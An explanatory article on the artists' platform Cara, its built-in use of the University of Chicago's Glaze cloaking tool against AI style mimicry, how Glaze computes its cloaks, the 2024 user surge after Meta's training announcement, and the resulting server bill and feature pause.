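# Glaze on Cara: an image-protection tool inside an artists' social platform

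## What is Cara, and what were its artists trying to prevent?

Cara is a website and mobile app where artists show portfolios, post to a social feed and look for work. The Singaporean photographer Jingna Zhang founded it with a handful of volunteers and opened it for public testing in January 2023. By August 2026 it had 1.5 million registered users and was still in beta, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026). On 1 December 2023 Cara added an option to run new posts through Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that slightly alters an artwork to keep AI models from learning the artist's style from it. Most people heard of the option only in mid-2024, when hundreds of thousands of artists joined Cara within weeks.

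The artists Cara was built for had two complaints. The sites where they kept their portfolios were filling with AI-generated pictures, which made human artists harder to find and hire. Companies had also trained the picture generators on artists' work, copied from the web without permission. A platform can address the first complaint fairly directly by keeping AI pictures out, but the second is much harder to address because of how the generators work.

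### Scraping, training and style mimicry

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two of the best known in 2022, are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects a huge number of captioned pictures. The training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can start from pure noise and a caption that wasn't in its training data, and remove the noise in steps until a new picture is left.

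Training an image generator takes billions of captioned images, which developers got largely by scraping, the automated copying of images or text from websites. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, lists more than five billion images with their captions. The Glaze team writes on its website that many artists have found significant numbers of their own pieces in such data, though nobody had asked, credited or paid them.

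Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a small set of images. A hobbyist can do it at home with pictures from an artist's portfolio, often using a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The fine-tuned model will then draw any subject in that artist's style when the prompt includes the artist's name. Using a fine-tuned model this way is called style mimicry.

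The Glaze team argues that an artist who is mimicked loses commissions and has their reputation diluted by poor copies, some of which still carry the artist's name in their metadata. The team also reports that art-school administrators and teachers have described plummeting enrolment. It bases this on conversations and gives no figures, and a fall in enrolment could have other causes. The harm to commissions is easier to believe, because a client who can produce a passable imitation for free has less reason to hire the original artist.

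Scraping, general training and style mimicry are separate events, and much of the confusion about Cara and Glaze comes from how often people treat them as one. A scraped picture is a copy on somebody else's disk, and it may never be used to train a model. When a Reddit user copied more than 12 million images from Cara in August 2026, PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) pointed out that training a base model takes billions of images, so these could not have produced a new generator by themselves. They could have been added to a larger dataset or used for fine-tuning, which requires only a few pictures.

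In general training, a developer includes the picture in a much larger dataset. One illustrator's whole output is then a tiny share of the data, and the finished model may reproduce little that anyone would recognise as theirs. But when Stable Diffusion came out, some artists objected that users could already imitate their style by typing "in the style of" and their name, according to *Creatives Fight Back*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This worked without fine-tuning if an artist's work appeared often enough in the training data. Fine-tuning made it possible to imitate artists whose work rarely appeared there.

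Mimicry does not require mass scraping. Someone can save a few dozen pictures by hand and fine-tune a model on them, so a site that blocked every automated crawler would still leave its artists open to imitation. Glaze is meant to spoil fine-tuning on an individual style, but a scraper can copy a glazed picture as easily as any other, and a developer can still put it in a general training set.

### ArtStation and the founding of Cara

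In 2022 professional artists in games and film mostly kept their portfolios on ArtStation, which then belonged to Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Luke Plunkett, a journalist who ran an art feature at the games site Kotaku for over a decade, estimated in *ArtStation Has New Owners* (2026) that 90 to 95 per cent of the feature's portfolio links led to ArtStation. An argument over what ArtStation would host was therefore also about how artists found jobs.

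That December, thousands of artists posted the same protest image on ArtStation and demanded that it remove AI content. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quoted Jon Neimeister, a lead 2D artist on the game *SMITE*. Setting aside the wider debate about AI art, he argued that art directors used ArtStation to look for talent. If AI pictures flooded it, he said, the directors and the artists would both leave, and another site would take its place.

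ArtStation declined to ban AI images. 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the No to AI-Generated Images Protest* reported that the company instead promised to let artists mark whether developers could train on their work, but did not plan to set a mark by default. ArtStation then introduced a "NoAI" tag and changed its terms of service to prohibit training AI art generators on tagged work. Artists who left the tag off neither allowed nor forbade such training. Whether that training was legal depended on copyright law, which the company called "new and unsettled" on this point in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022).

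ArtStation's explanation for leaving the tag off by default caused lasting anger. The company wrote that it did not want to become a gatekeeper with terms that "stifle AI research and commercialization". The same sentence limited this to research that respects artists' choices and copyright law, and the company added that it had no business deals with AI art generators, so the statement was milder than it appears in later retellings. But a different default was possible, since DeviantArt, an older art site, had also begun with a tag that members had to request and then applied it to every upload after they objected.

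ArtStation did not turn its NoAI tag on by default until early September 2026, after Epic had sold it to the 3D-art company KitBash in August. The new owners applied the tag to new and existing work and announced measures to block known AI crawlers, but they still allowed AI-generated art, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*.

Zhang had hoped for a ban in 2022, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*, and took the statement about AI research as a betrayal. She is a fashion and fine art photographer who had shot for *Harper's Bazaar* and *Elle* by the age of 21, as she recalled in Singapore Global Network's *5Qs with Zhang Jingna, Fashion and Fine Art Photographer*. She was also an early member of CGHUB, an older online community for digital artists, and had worked alongside artists in the industry for 20 years. She is a plaintiff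 in two American class actions over the use of artists' work in AI training, one of them against Google.

According to the encyclopedia article *Cara (app)*, Cara's web address was registered on 15 December 2022, and public testing opened 18 days later, on 2 January 2023. The small team listed on Cara's About page includes an engineer who had worked with Zhang's esports team a decade earlier and a PhD student who had once been active on DeviantArt. They first tested the site with friends, including art directors and lead artists who had worked at large game studios. Cara was meant to serve the entertainment industry first because its artists had been most affected by ArtStation's decision. In PetaPixel's *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping* (2023), Zhang said the team wanted a platform where people could easily find human-made art.

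Anyone can join for free. New members get a community account by default. Portfolio accounts work the same way but have a status badge. Zhang paid the running costs herself, with help from donations. The app also takes optional supporter payments of $5 to $50.

Zhang said she had purposely avoided venture capital so that investors could not interfere with Cara or its artists. In 2024, however, with far more users to pay for, she told Creative Bloq that she was considering outside investment among other sources of income, so the common description of Cara as having refused venture capital is only partly true. She wanted her team to stay in control, which she acknowledged made raising money a lot harder. One idea was to register Cara as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put a stated mission ahead of profit. Some users reacted to the word "investor" by telling her to shut the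 site down instead. As of August 2026, Nanda still described Cara as run by volunteers and funded by Zhang.

### Cara's rules and defences

Cara's position on AI images is more conditional than its reputation as the anti-AI app suggests. The team writes on the About page that it will not host AI-generated portfolios unless regulation resolves the ethical and privacy problems with training datasets. If laws are passed that clearly protect artists, the team would want AI-generated content labeled so that the public could still search for human work. It criticizes sites that promise "no AI forever" without considering that artists may have to use the technology in their jobs, and it expects the creative industries to use AI heavily.

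Cara enforces the rule with automatic detection by Hive, a content-moderation firm. According to Hive's *ai-generated-image-detection*, the software classifies each image as AI-generated or not, gives a confidence score, and can also identify the generator that probably made the image. Zhang at first didn't disclose the detection method, saying that such secrecy was standard practice for avoiding abuse. She named Hive in April 2023 because, she said, artists already knew the tool. It is less clear which parts of Cara the check covers. Zhang spoke of filtering out AI uploads in general, but Cara Project, the company behind the app, advertises a detector that removes AI images from portfolios and makes no such promise about the social feed.

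All of this addresses the complaint that AI pictures crowd out human ones, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the human ones. Cara's first measure against copying was the NoAI tag.

A NoAI tag is a machine-readable request that AI developers not collect an image. It is a short piece of text in a web page's code, where visitors do not normally see it. According to Sketchfab, a site for 3D models, a generative AI program can read the tag and skip the tagged item. The tag does not block downloads, so it works only if the person running the scraper has programmed it to look for the tag and obey it. Entrepreneur magazine compared it to a "do not enter" sign. Cara automatically tags every upload, a default that ArtStation had turned down.

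Such a tag may have some legal use as a record of refusal. ArtStation presented its own version as a way for artists to make their wishes clear whatever the state of copyright law. But when DeviantArt introduced its tags, *Creatives Fight Back* found it unclear what consequences a developer would face for training on the images anyway. According to Nanda, Cara states plainly in its FAQ that the tags will not deter people determined to scrape.

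Zhang told followers in August 2026 that Cara also had anti-bot and anti-scraping measures, and that it used its robots.txt file to tell bots not to scrape for AI. A robots.txt file is a plain text file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. Like the tag, it works only on crawlers whose operators choose to respect it. Cara also stayed out of federated services, in which independently run servers pass posts to one another, because Zhang wanted to make clear that Cara did not want its users' data scraped. She said this decision had made the site unpopular with some artists.

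### The Glaze Project

These measures all try to keep pictures from people who would misuse them, and none has any effect once a copy is out. Glaze changes the picture itself, on the assumption that copies will get out. A research group at the University of Chicago, led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao, first released the tool in March 2023. The group funds Glaze with research grants and gives it away, with no company behind it. It has kept the code closed because anyone who could read exactly how Glaze alters an image would find it easier to design a way around it. The researchers do not offer Glaze as a permanent solution. They hope it will protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take hold. Zhang is in a similar position, since she is suing AI companies while running a platform. She is also one of six artists whose work the Glaze team shows as samples, and the entry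 beside her photographs gives the address of her page on Cara.

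## How did Glaze work inside Cara?

Cara named its built-in option Cara Glaze. The artist uploaded an ordinary picture, Glaze computed a cloak (the small change it adds to an image), and Cara published the altered version. Computing a cloak takes about a minute on a good graphics card and several times longer without one, so many artists wanted to use someone else's machine. The computing time is probably also why Cara rationed the feature.

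### How Glaze computes a cloak

Stable Diffusion's feature extractor compresses each picture into a shorter set of numbers, called its features, and the generator learns from those rather than directly from the pixels. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features. Glaze exploits this by searching for a version of an artwork that looks like the original to people but whose features resemble those of a work in another style.

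The same idea already existed for photographs of faces. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) tested two tools that hide people from facial recognition, Fawkes and LowKey, and found that they protected artists poorly even when the changes to the image were highly visible. A face-recognition model's features mostly record whose face it is, but an image generator's features also record objects, positions and colours, because it has to rebuild a whole picture from them. A tool that alters all of these at once wastes most of its permitted change on things unrelated to style.

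Changing only the style features would be better, but nobody can say in general which ones those are. Impressionism probably depends more on colour and cubism more on shape, and an artist's style can appear in different features from one picture to the next. The researchers got around this by making a second picture that differs from the first almost only in style, and using the difference between the two to identify the style features.

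The Glaze team's website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that would register with an AI model as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. To create this effect, Glaze first chooses a target style. It runs the artist's pictures through the feature extractor and averages the results to find the centre of the artist's style. It does the same for a list of other artists and styles, which had 1,119 entries in the paper's experiments. Then it ranks them by distance from the artist's centre, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and picks one at random.

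A target style close to the artist's own would be a poor choice, because moving an Impressionist painting towards Fauvism might make no visible difference to what a model later produces. A very distant style is presumably too hard to reach with a barely visible change. If the random pick is Pollock, the artist should keep that target for later work, since Shan and colleagues expect the strongest effect when every cloak shifts towards the same style.

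Next, Glaze makes a style-transferred copy of the portrait. Stable Diffusion can do this itself, given the portrait and a written description of the target style. The sitter and the pose stay roughly the same, but dripped paint replaces the charcoal shading. The artist never posts this copy. Glaze needs it only as something to aim at while it searches for the cloak:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x|<p$$

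Here $x$ is the charcoal portrait and $\delta_x$ is the cloak, so $x+\delta_x$ is the glazed portrait. $T$ is the target style and $\Omega$ is the style-transfer model, so $\Omega(x,T)$ is the Pollock copy. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two sets of features are. $|\delta_x|$ is how noticeable the change is to a person, and $p$ is the most that Glaze allows. Glaze looks for the change that brings the portrait's features closest to the copy's without becoming too noticeable. Both pictures show the same sitter in the same pose, so most of the distance between their features comes from style, and the cloak mainly reduces that difference.

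To measure noticeability, Glaze uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which estimates with a neural network how different two images look to people. The software then folds the limit into a single quantity to minimise:

$$\big\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta_x)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x)-p,\ 0\big)$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the two sets of features. The right-hand term is a penalty that stays at zero while the cloak is within the limit and grows once the cloak exceeds it, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the excess counts. In the experiments, the software adjusted each cloak 500 times in small steps. For the portrait, early steps can move the features towards the Pollock copy without incurring a penalty. Once the change becomes too noticeable, the penalty takes effect, and later steps have to bring the features closer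 to the copy with the same amount of visible change.

Shan and colleagues set $p$ at 0.05 after showing 1,156 artists pairs of original and cloaked works. More than 92 per cent said they were willing to post the cloaked version at that setting. A fainter cloak, at 0.03, raised the figure only to 94.3 per cent. About a third would have accepted a cloak at 0.2, which is plainly visible. Most of the artists already put watermarks on their pictures or posted them at reduced resolution, which makes this tolerance less surprising.

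The finished portrait still looks like a charcoal drawing, perhaps with some faint texture. Its features have moved towards Pollock's style but may not have reached it, and the website's example makes the effect sound more complete than the paper does. Shan and colleagues expected a blend, so a model fine-tuned on a few dozen such portraits and asked for a new one by the same artist should mix charcoal realism with dripped paint. The result would be little use to someone who wanted a convincing imitation, though it would probably still show a recognisable face. In the experiments, captioning software described the cloaked pictures correctly, probably because the cloaks changed the style and not the subject.

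All of this depends on the feature extractor, $\Phi$. The artist's copy of Glaze has to use a particular one, and the mimic may use another. The researchers first assumed that both would use Stable Diffusion's, since most mimics fine-tuned that model, and then tested what happened when the extractors differed.

### From the desktop program to WebGlaze

Shan and colleagues found that Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX, a powerful graphics card, and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. At those speeds, a portfolio of 30 pictures would take 36 minutes on the card and more than three and a half hours on the processor. Glaze 1.0 could run without a separate graphics card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*. But the program existed only for Windows and Mac computers, so an artist who worked on a phone or tablet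 could not use it.

The researchers had designed Glaze for people who uploaded their art from desktop computers, but they soon found that many artists had older machines without graphics processors, and that many did most of their work on tablets and phones. Artists had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and the researchers received many messages asking for a web version.

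In August 2023 the team opened WebGlaze, a free, invite-only service that runs Glaze on servers the team operates. An artist uploads an image through a web form, chooses an intensity and enters an email address. The server computes the cloak and emails back the result. The team promises to delete both the original and the glazed image immediately afterwards. It first rented servers from Amazon, using research grants and some free credits, and later moved the work to a machine in the basement of its university building. Each user has daily and weekly limits, and the team asks anyone whose desktop version runs well to keep using it, to leave more capacity for others.

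Choosing the right intensity was difficult. WebGlaze originally checked automatically whether a cloak was strong enough, but the team found that the check could detect only whether the new style had appeared in generated images, not how much of the artist's old style remained. As a result, some artists' styles stayed visible in the imitations. An update in early October removed the check. WebGlaze now assigns an artist's first image to a broad style category and recommends an intensity for that category, with two stronger settings available.

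WebGlaze solved the hardware problem but added extra steps. To post a glazed picture on Cara, users had to upload the original to WebGlaze, wait for an email, save the glazed version and upload that to Cara. According to PetaPixel, this is why Cara's developers wanted Glaze inside the app.

The Glaze team may have had its own reason to like the idea, since it had to screen WebGlaze applicants one by one to keep out AI users. Arts Help, an arts publication, argued that the team would not have to worry about this with Cara because verified human artists would be using the tool. That overstated Cara's checks, since anyone could open an account and the AI filter examined pictures, not the people who posted them. In April 2024 Zhang complained that some people were creating several accounts and using up the daily Glaze allowance on each, without otherwise taking part in the community.

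### Posting with Cara Glaze

Cara announced the feature on 1 December 2023 in a blog post titled "Introducing: Cara Glaze". Portfolio accounts got it first, and community accounts were to follow in waves over the next few weeks. PetaPixel described the integration as an early beta and reported more than 5,000 sign-ups to the waiting list in the first week. That was high demand for a site that had only about 40,000 users shortly before its sudden growth in mid-2024.

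Artists using the Cara Glaze dashboard could upload several images or apply Glaze to an entire post. They also chose the intensity. A higher setting gives more protection but makes Glaze's changes easier to see, especially on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A cartoonist therefore had more reason to be wary of a high setting than someone posting a textured charcoal drawing.

Cara published the post only after the processing had finished, and images presumably queued for the servers at busy times. When the post went live, Cara notified the artist by email and in the app. The artist did not have to download anything or keep the browser open while waiting.

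Cara's Glaze feature had a daily allowance of credits, so a person who posted a lot could not have used it on everything. Press coverage could give the impression that everything on the site was protected. 80 Level's *Anti-AI Art Portfolio Platform Cara Reaches 300,000 Users* (2024) reported that new posts automatically had Glaze applied, and PetaPixel had used similar words at the launch. Neither mentioned any treatment of pictures already on Cara, which had been open for 11 months by then.

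Cara advised artists who ran out of credits to use the desktop program or WebGlaze, according to a passage that the illustrator Revoy quoted in *A critique of Cara.app* (2024). The size of the credit allowance is not public. In *New Social Media App for artist*, a discussion on the forum of the painting program Krita, one user gave an impression consistent with Cara's advice, describing its Glaze as a limited option and warning that frequent posters would need to run Glaze elsewhere. The artists who posted most therefore still had to take the extra steps that the integration was supposed to remove. In late May 2024, Cara paused Glaze because of what Arts Help (2024) described as security and access issues.

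### Who processed the images, and what happened to the originals?

It is not public whose machines did the glazing for Cara or who paid for them. Cara may have sent images to the Glaze team's servers or rented its own. Daily credits would make sense either way, since each picture takes up a graphics processor for about a minute. It is also not public which version of Glaze Cara ran or how quickly it received updates. An update cannot improve the cloak in a published picture, so an artist who wanted to use a newer version would have had to glaze the original again and replace the post.

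It is also not publicly known whether Cara kept the unglazed originals. The desktop program avoids this issue because it runs offline and sends no art to anyone. On Cara, as on WebGlaze, artists had to upload an unprotected file, but the Glaze team promises immediate deletion only for WebGlaze. If Cara stored originals at addresses that scrapers could reach, they could have copied those files and avoided the cloaks. Private storage would have been much safer, though a break-in could still have exposed the files.

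### The plan to add Nightshade

At the launch, Cara also promised to add Nightshade once the Glaze team made it available. Nightshade is a companion tool that alters images so that a model trained on them learns wrong connections between words and pictures. For example, the model might draw cats when someone asks for dogs. The University of Chicago's computer science department presented it in January 2024 as "data poisoning to fight generative AI". The addition was significant because Nightshade, unlike Glaze, is meant to make general training on scraped pictures more costly.

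The Chicago researchers released Nightshade that same month, but there is no sign that Cara ever added it. In 2026 Cara's About page listed Cara Glaze among the site's features and did not mention Nightshade, although the list ended with "and more". The Glaze team's website still presented Nightshade as a separate tool that artists could run on their own computers before uploading a picture to Cara or anywhere else.

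## Why did artists flock to Cara in 2024, and what happened to its servers and to Glaze?

Cara had offered Glaze for six months before most artists heard of the site. They came in the last days of May 2024 because of a dispute over Instagram. The rush began a day after Cara paused Glaze for community accounts, the default type for new users.

### Meta's training plans

In May 2024, Chris Cox, the chief product officer of Instagram's owner Meta, said that the company trained its image generator, Emu, on public photos and text from Instagram and Facebook. According to Deseret News (2024), he said Meta left out private posts and things people shared with friends, but "we do train on things that are public". This exception did little for working artists, many of whom keep their accounts public to attract business, as KSL's *'I feel violated'* pointed out. In Business Insider's *Artists are terrified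 Instagram is stealing their work* (2024), three artists said they feared that their posts would help Emu imitate their style and put them out of work.

Meta also notified users in the European Union and the UK that it would train on their posts from 26 June unless they objected. KSL reported that training was already under way in the United States and that Americans had received no advance notice. An American artist who deleted an Instagram account in June could not take back pictures that Meta had already used. Many people took 26 June as the worldwide start date, and Creative Boom's *Everyone's talking about Cara... but is it any good?* gave it as the date Meta would begin.

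The right to object also depended on where an artist lived. According to Entrepreneur, European and British law required Meta to offer it, but American law did not. The Washington Post's *Artists flee Instagram for new app Cara* reported that, according to a Meta spokesman, the company had no opt-out option, though people in some places could object. An animation student in Singapore complained to Business Insider that he had no such choice.

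Europeans who wanted to opt out of Meta's AI training had to find a form first. Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training* noted that there was no simple opt-out button. In the Krita forum discussion *New Social Media App for artist*, one person called the form "quite well hidden" and said that having to fill it in pushed them to join Cara. Another had their objection accepted in barely two minutes. Business Insider described a much less helpful form, which asked for evidence that a person's details had appeared in Meta's AI output and stated that Meta would not grant requests automatically. The forum users mentioned no such demand, so they had probably filled in a different form. Even after accepting an objection, Meta could still use an artist's picture if it appeared in somebody else's post, and fans often repost art they like.

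Meta had planned to start training in Europe on 26 June 2024, but it paused the plan in mid-June at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. By then, Cara already had more than 900,000 users. In April 2025, Fortune carried an AFP report that Meta would train on European users' public content and conversations. The training began in late May, about eleven months later than first planned.

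The argument over consent at Meta continued in July 2026, when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out of Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The union was mainly worried about people's likenesses, but the talent agency CAA also demanded consent for the use of creative work.

### Older complaints about Instagram

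AI training was the immediate reason artists rushed to Cara, but many were already unhappy with Instagram. Creative Boom, which had declared Instagram "dead to us" in April, cited falling engagement and an algorithm that hid artists' posts from their own followers. Professional artists told Business Insider that they felt forced to buy advertisements to be seen. Christina Kent, a San Francisco painter with nearly 75,000 followers, said she could not build a business on one platform because Instagram could take away her audience by changing its algorithm.

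Cara had no advertisements and no recommendation algorithm, and users could see posts from the people they followed in chronological order. Zhang told Creative Bloq that visibility problems come largely from having billions of users posting about everything, and that Cara avoided them by being small and devoted to one subject. She wanted to add recommendations eventually because not all newcomers would like the site's dominant style of art.

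### How fast Cara grew

Press accounts of Cara's growth give different starting figures. PetaPixel's *Cara App, an Anti-AI and Instagram Alternative, Explodes in Popularity* (2024) reported that Cara grew from 40,000 to 700,000 users in a week. Slashdot's *Artists Are Deleting Instagram For New App Cara*, which quoted Fast Company, reported fewer than 100,000 profiles on 31 May and more than 300,000 on 2 June. 80 Level reported that the number had grown sixfold over the weekend to 300,000, which implies about 50,000 beforehand.

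These figures are compatible if the rush started shortly before the weekend. Luke Plunkett wrote in Aftermath's *Fed Up With Meta's AI Bullshit, Artists Are Fleeing* that from Thursday 30 May nearly every artist he followed began posting links to a Cara portfolio. A count from before that Thursday would be about 40,000, and one from the Friday or Saturday could be anywhere up to 100,000. Most later figures come from Zhang. She announced the half-million mark on 4 June in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, and Silicon Republic's *Instagram rival Cara faces crashes and hefty bills from user surge* (2024) cited her for more than 900,000 by 9 June.

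| Date | Users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rush | about 40,000 | PetaPixel |
| 31 May 2024 | under 100,000 | Slashdot |
| 2 June 2024 | over 300,000 | Slashdot |
| 4 June 2024 | over 500,000 | Dataconomy |
| 6 June 2024 | 700,000 | Aftermath |
| 9 June 2024 | over 900,000 | Silicon Republic |
| Summer 2024 | over 1 million | Creative Bloq |
| August 2026 | 1.5 million | Nanda |

Cara gained around 120,000 accounts a day between 1 and 6 June 2024, then an average of about 1,000 a day until late August 2026. The total counts registrations, so it includes people who never came back after their first visit. It also includes some accounts that never belonged to artists. Zhang wrote during the rush that spammers and bots had started to find the site.

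### Did artists leave Instagram?

Plunkett saw many artists announce that they were deleting their Facebook and Instagram accounts as they posted their Cara links. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who is suing AI companies, planned to upload her art only to Cara and her own website, and to post links or glazed screenshots elsewhere. She was keeping her other accounts to talk to people.

The artists who spoke to reporters more often described Cara as an addition to Instagram than as a replacement. Kent kept Instagram because her collectors were there, and opened a Cara account and a YouTube channel to avoid depending on any one company. Meridian Culpepper, an animation artist in Los Angeles, stayed on Instagram because she wanted to fight for the right to opt out of Meta's AI training. An artist in Utah told KSL that she had spent 12 years building her following and would find it very hard to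 recreate. Rob Lowe, who works as Supermundane, joined Cara and opted out of Meta's training, but stayed on Instagram because he doubted he had the energy to make a new platform work.

Cara also had few visitors who weren't artists. Photographer Thom Bartley told Creative Boom that he would need "normal" people there, because other creatives were not his clients. This was a serious limitation for painters who sell to collectors and illustrators who sell prints to fans. It mattered less to artists looking for work at game studios, since art directors browse portfolio sites and Cara had a jobs board.

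### The Vercel bill

Cara ran on Vercel, a cloud hosting company, and used its serverless functions, which are pieces of code that the hosting company runs only when a request comes in. If a thousand requests arrive together, the company can run a thousand copies, and the customer pays for the use. With an ordinary rented server, the site's owner pays a fixed fee, and the site slows down or fails when too many people visit. Most serverless services charge for the whole time a function runs, including time spent waiting for an answer from another system, according to *Are Your Lambdas Costing You More to Wait Than to Compute?*, a post by DBOS, which sells an alternative.

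This arrangement is expensive for a busy social network. When someone likes a picture, a function typically has to send the like to the database and wait for confirmation. The artist's phone then makes further requests to fetch the notification. Zhang told Creative Bloq that image hosting was only about 15 per cent of Cara's expenses. Comments, likes and notifications cost the most because they constantly called the server and the database. Her volunteers had not written the code for a site of this size, so it probably made more of these calls than necessary.

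On 6 June Zhang received a notice that $96,280 would be added to her server bill, according to Creative Bloq's *Artists stand up for their rights against AI threats*. That was about 14 cents for each account Cara had that day. Cara was free to use, and Zhang was paying for it herself. She doubted the figure at first and wrote on X that it did not match the site's request logs.

Vercel replied publicly that the traffic was legitimate, according to Trancy's video transcript *when your serverless computing bill goes parabolic*. The narrator added that Vercel had sent several warning emails and that Cara had not set a budget limit. In *Four Ways to Reduce Your Vercel Serverless Costs*, Oz described an app that reached 500,000 users practically overnight and had no spending limit, despite 12 emails and a personal approach from Vercel. Oz, who considered the bill avoidable, did not name the customer,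 but it was almost certainly Cara.

A spending limit of this kind would have kept the bill down, but it works by pausing the project, so it would have taken Cara offline just as the app was overtaking Twitter and Reddit in the App Store's social networking chart. Lowering the bill without an outage would have required more efficient code or different hosting before the new users arrived, and Zhang had planned for slow growth.

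Vercel staff contacted her about possible help, according to the blog post *A Look Into Cara* (2024). The amount she finally paid is not public. Oz mentions that Vercel once waived another customer's entire surprise bill.

Supporters sent money through the donation site Buy Me a Coffee, where *A Look Into Cara* counted 6,711 of them on 7 June. About $14 from each would have covered the $96,280 charge. Its author assumed that the charge represented roughly one week of traffic, so each supporter would have had to give around $60 a month to keep up, which the author thought unlikely. This estimate is rough because the billing period was uncertain and traffic might have fallen after the first rush. Donations could plausibly pay for one bad week, but they were a much less reliable way to fund the site. Traffic was still costing Zhang money in August 2026, when the first of that month's scrapers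 added a few thousand dollars to her server fees.

### The crashes

Despite the high bill, Cara was unreliable. It crashed on Sunday 2 June, and Zhang said the traffic had caused it to "crash like crazy" while her team worked around the clock. She told Creative Bloq that she slept every other day for the first few weeks. Some people could not sign up or log in. Members of the Krita forum found the home page slow and glitchy, though one said that refreshing usually helped. Kent could hardly post that week. Cara's AI detector also wrongly flagged one of her paintings as AI-generated, and she had not managed to get this corrected when she spoke to Business Insider.

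Cara's serverless functions could multiply almost without limit, but the site probably crashed because the database behind them could not keep up, a common problem with this design. Zhang identified the database as the main expense, but she did not say publicly that it caused the crashes.

### Why Cara paused Glaze

Cara announced that it was pausing Glaze before most of the newcomers arrived in June, so the common account that they overloaded the tool and forced Cara to switch it off doesn't fit the dates. The announcement, which also covered the security and access issues behind the pause, came on 29 May in a notice titled "Site Status & Known Issues". Two days later, Cara still had fewer than 100,000 users.

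The trouble with Glaze had also started earlier. On 24 April, Zhang complained about people with several accounts. Someone with 20 accounts could glaze 20 times as much as someone with one. This probably explains why Cara paused the feature only for community accounts, since anyone could open as many of those as they liked.

Growth may still have played some part. A member of the Krita forum summarised Cara's blog as saying that an influx of new members and attacks had overwhelmed the site, and that Glaze was disabled. Meta was already sending notices to Europeans in late May, so some of that influx could have come before the pause. Cara may just as easily have updated its notice afterwards. Most likely, abuse and security problems led to the pause, and the influx then made it much harder to reopen the feature.

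Cara did not explain the security issue. Fake accounts could have used up computing time. They could also have let someone collect many pictures before and after cloaking, which would help in trying to defeat Glaze, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this on Cara.

### How much computing Glaze would have needed

Glaze and the website put different loads on Cara. Every visit, like and comment adds to the hosting load, and the server has to respond at once. Glaze only has work to do when an artist asks for a cloak, and the picture can wait in a queue, but each one then occupies a processor for a minute or more. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the number of processors needed is:

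$$\text{processors}=\frac{\text{images per day}\times\text{minutes per image}}{1{,}440}$$

If a tenth of Cara's users had each glazed five images a day when it had 650,000 accounts, 65,000 people would have glazed 325,000 images a day. The tenth is a guess, but a plausible one, since PetaPixel reported over 5,000 people on the Glaze waiting list when Cara had at most about 40,000 users. At the 1.2 minutes per image that the Glaze researchers measured on a Titan RTX card, Cara would have needed about 271 such cards running nonstop. At two minutes per image, it would have needed about 451 cards, and at the 7.3 minutes they measured on an ordinary processor, nearly 1,650 processors.

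With 40,000 users and the same habits, 17 cards would have been enough. If 100 people had each run 20 accounts and glazed five images a day on every account, their 10,000 daily images would have kept more than eight of those 17 cards busy. Cara's own figures are not public and could differ a good deal, but abuse alone could have strained a small service before the influx of users. Opening Glaze to everyone in June would have taken roughly 16 times as much computing as before.

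The pause also makes it unlikely that Glaze added much to the Vercel bill, since newcomers with community accounts could not use the tool in the first days of June, when the charges were building up.

### Is Glaze available on Cara now?

Most people who joined in the rush therefore came to a site whose best-known protection they could not use. Many would not have learned this from the press. Fast Company described Cara Glaze in early June as a tool users could apply a limited number of times, and the passage Slashdot quoted did not mention the pause. Aftermath first wrote that Cara ran every uploaded image through Glaze, then corrected this to say that artists had the option. Ortiz joined mainly because Cara would not train AI models on her art against her wishes, a promise it could keep with Glaze switched off.

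It is not publicly clear whether or when community accounts regained access to Glaze. The pause of 29 May applied only to those accounts. Cara Project still lists "Glaze integration" among the app's features without specifying account types, so the listing could be accurate even if only portfolio accounts have access.

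## How much protection did artists on Cara get?

An artist who managed to glaze a picture on Cara made it harder for an ordinary hobbyist to imitate their style, though researchers soon found ways around Glaze's protection. Artists had very little protection against scraping, as three people demonstrated in August 2026. No one has published tests of pictures glazed through Cara, so the evidence on mimicry comes from tests of Glaze itself.

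### What artists thought of the imitations

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge Glaze because they doubted that any automatic measure could tell whether an imitation had captured someone's style. The researchers made the imitations themselves. Four working artists each gave them 26 to 34 private pictures that appeared in no public training set, and the researchers added 30 works by each of 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80 per cent of an artist's pictures, with and without cloaks, then had it draw new pictures from captions of the works they had held back.

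Each rater saw four imitations beside four real works by the same artist and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The score is the percentage of raters who called the protection "successful" or "very successful". For current artists, it was 4.6 per cent without Glaze and 94.3 per cent with it. The ratings covered only 13 artists, four current and nine historical. The score measures how many raters judged the protection successful, not how many artists would be safe.

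For the full set of artists, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether the imitations had moved to a different genre, and about 96 per cent had. This test is coarse, since two illustrators in the same genre can have quite different styles.

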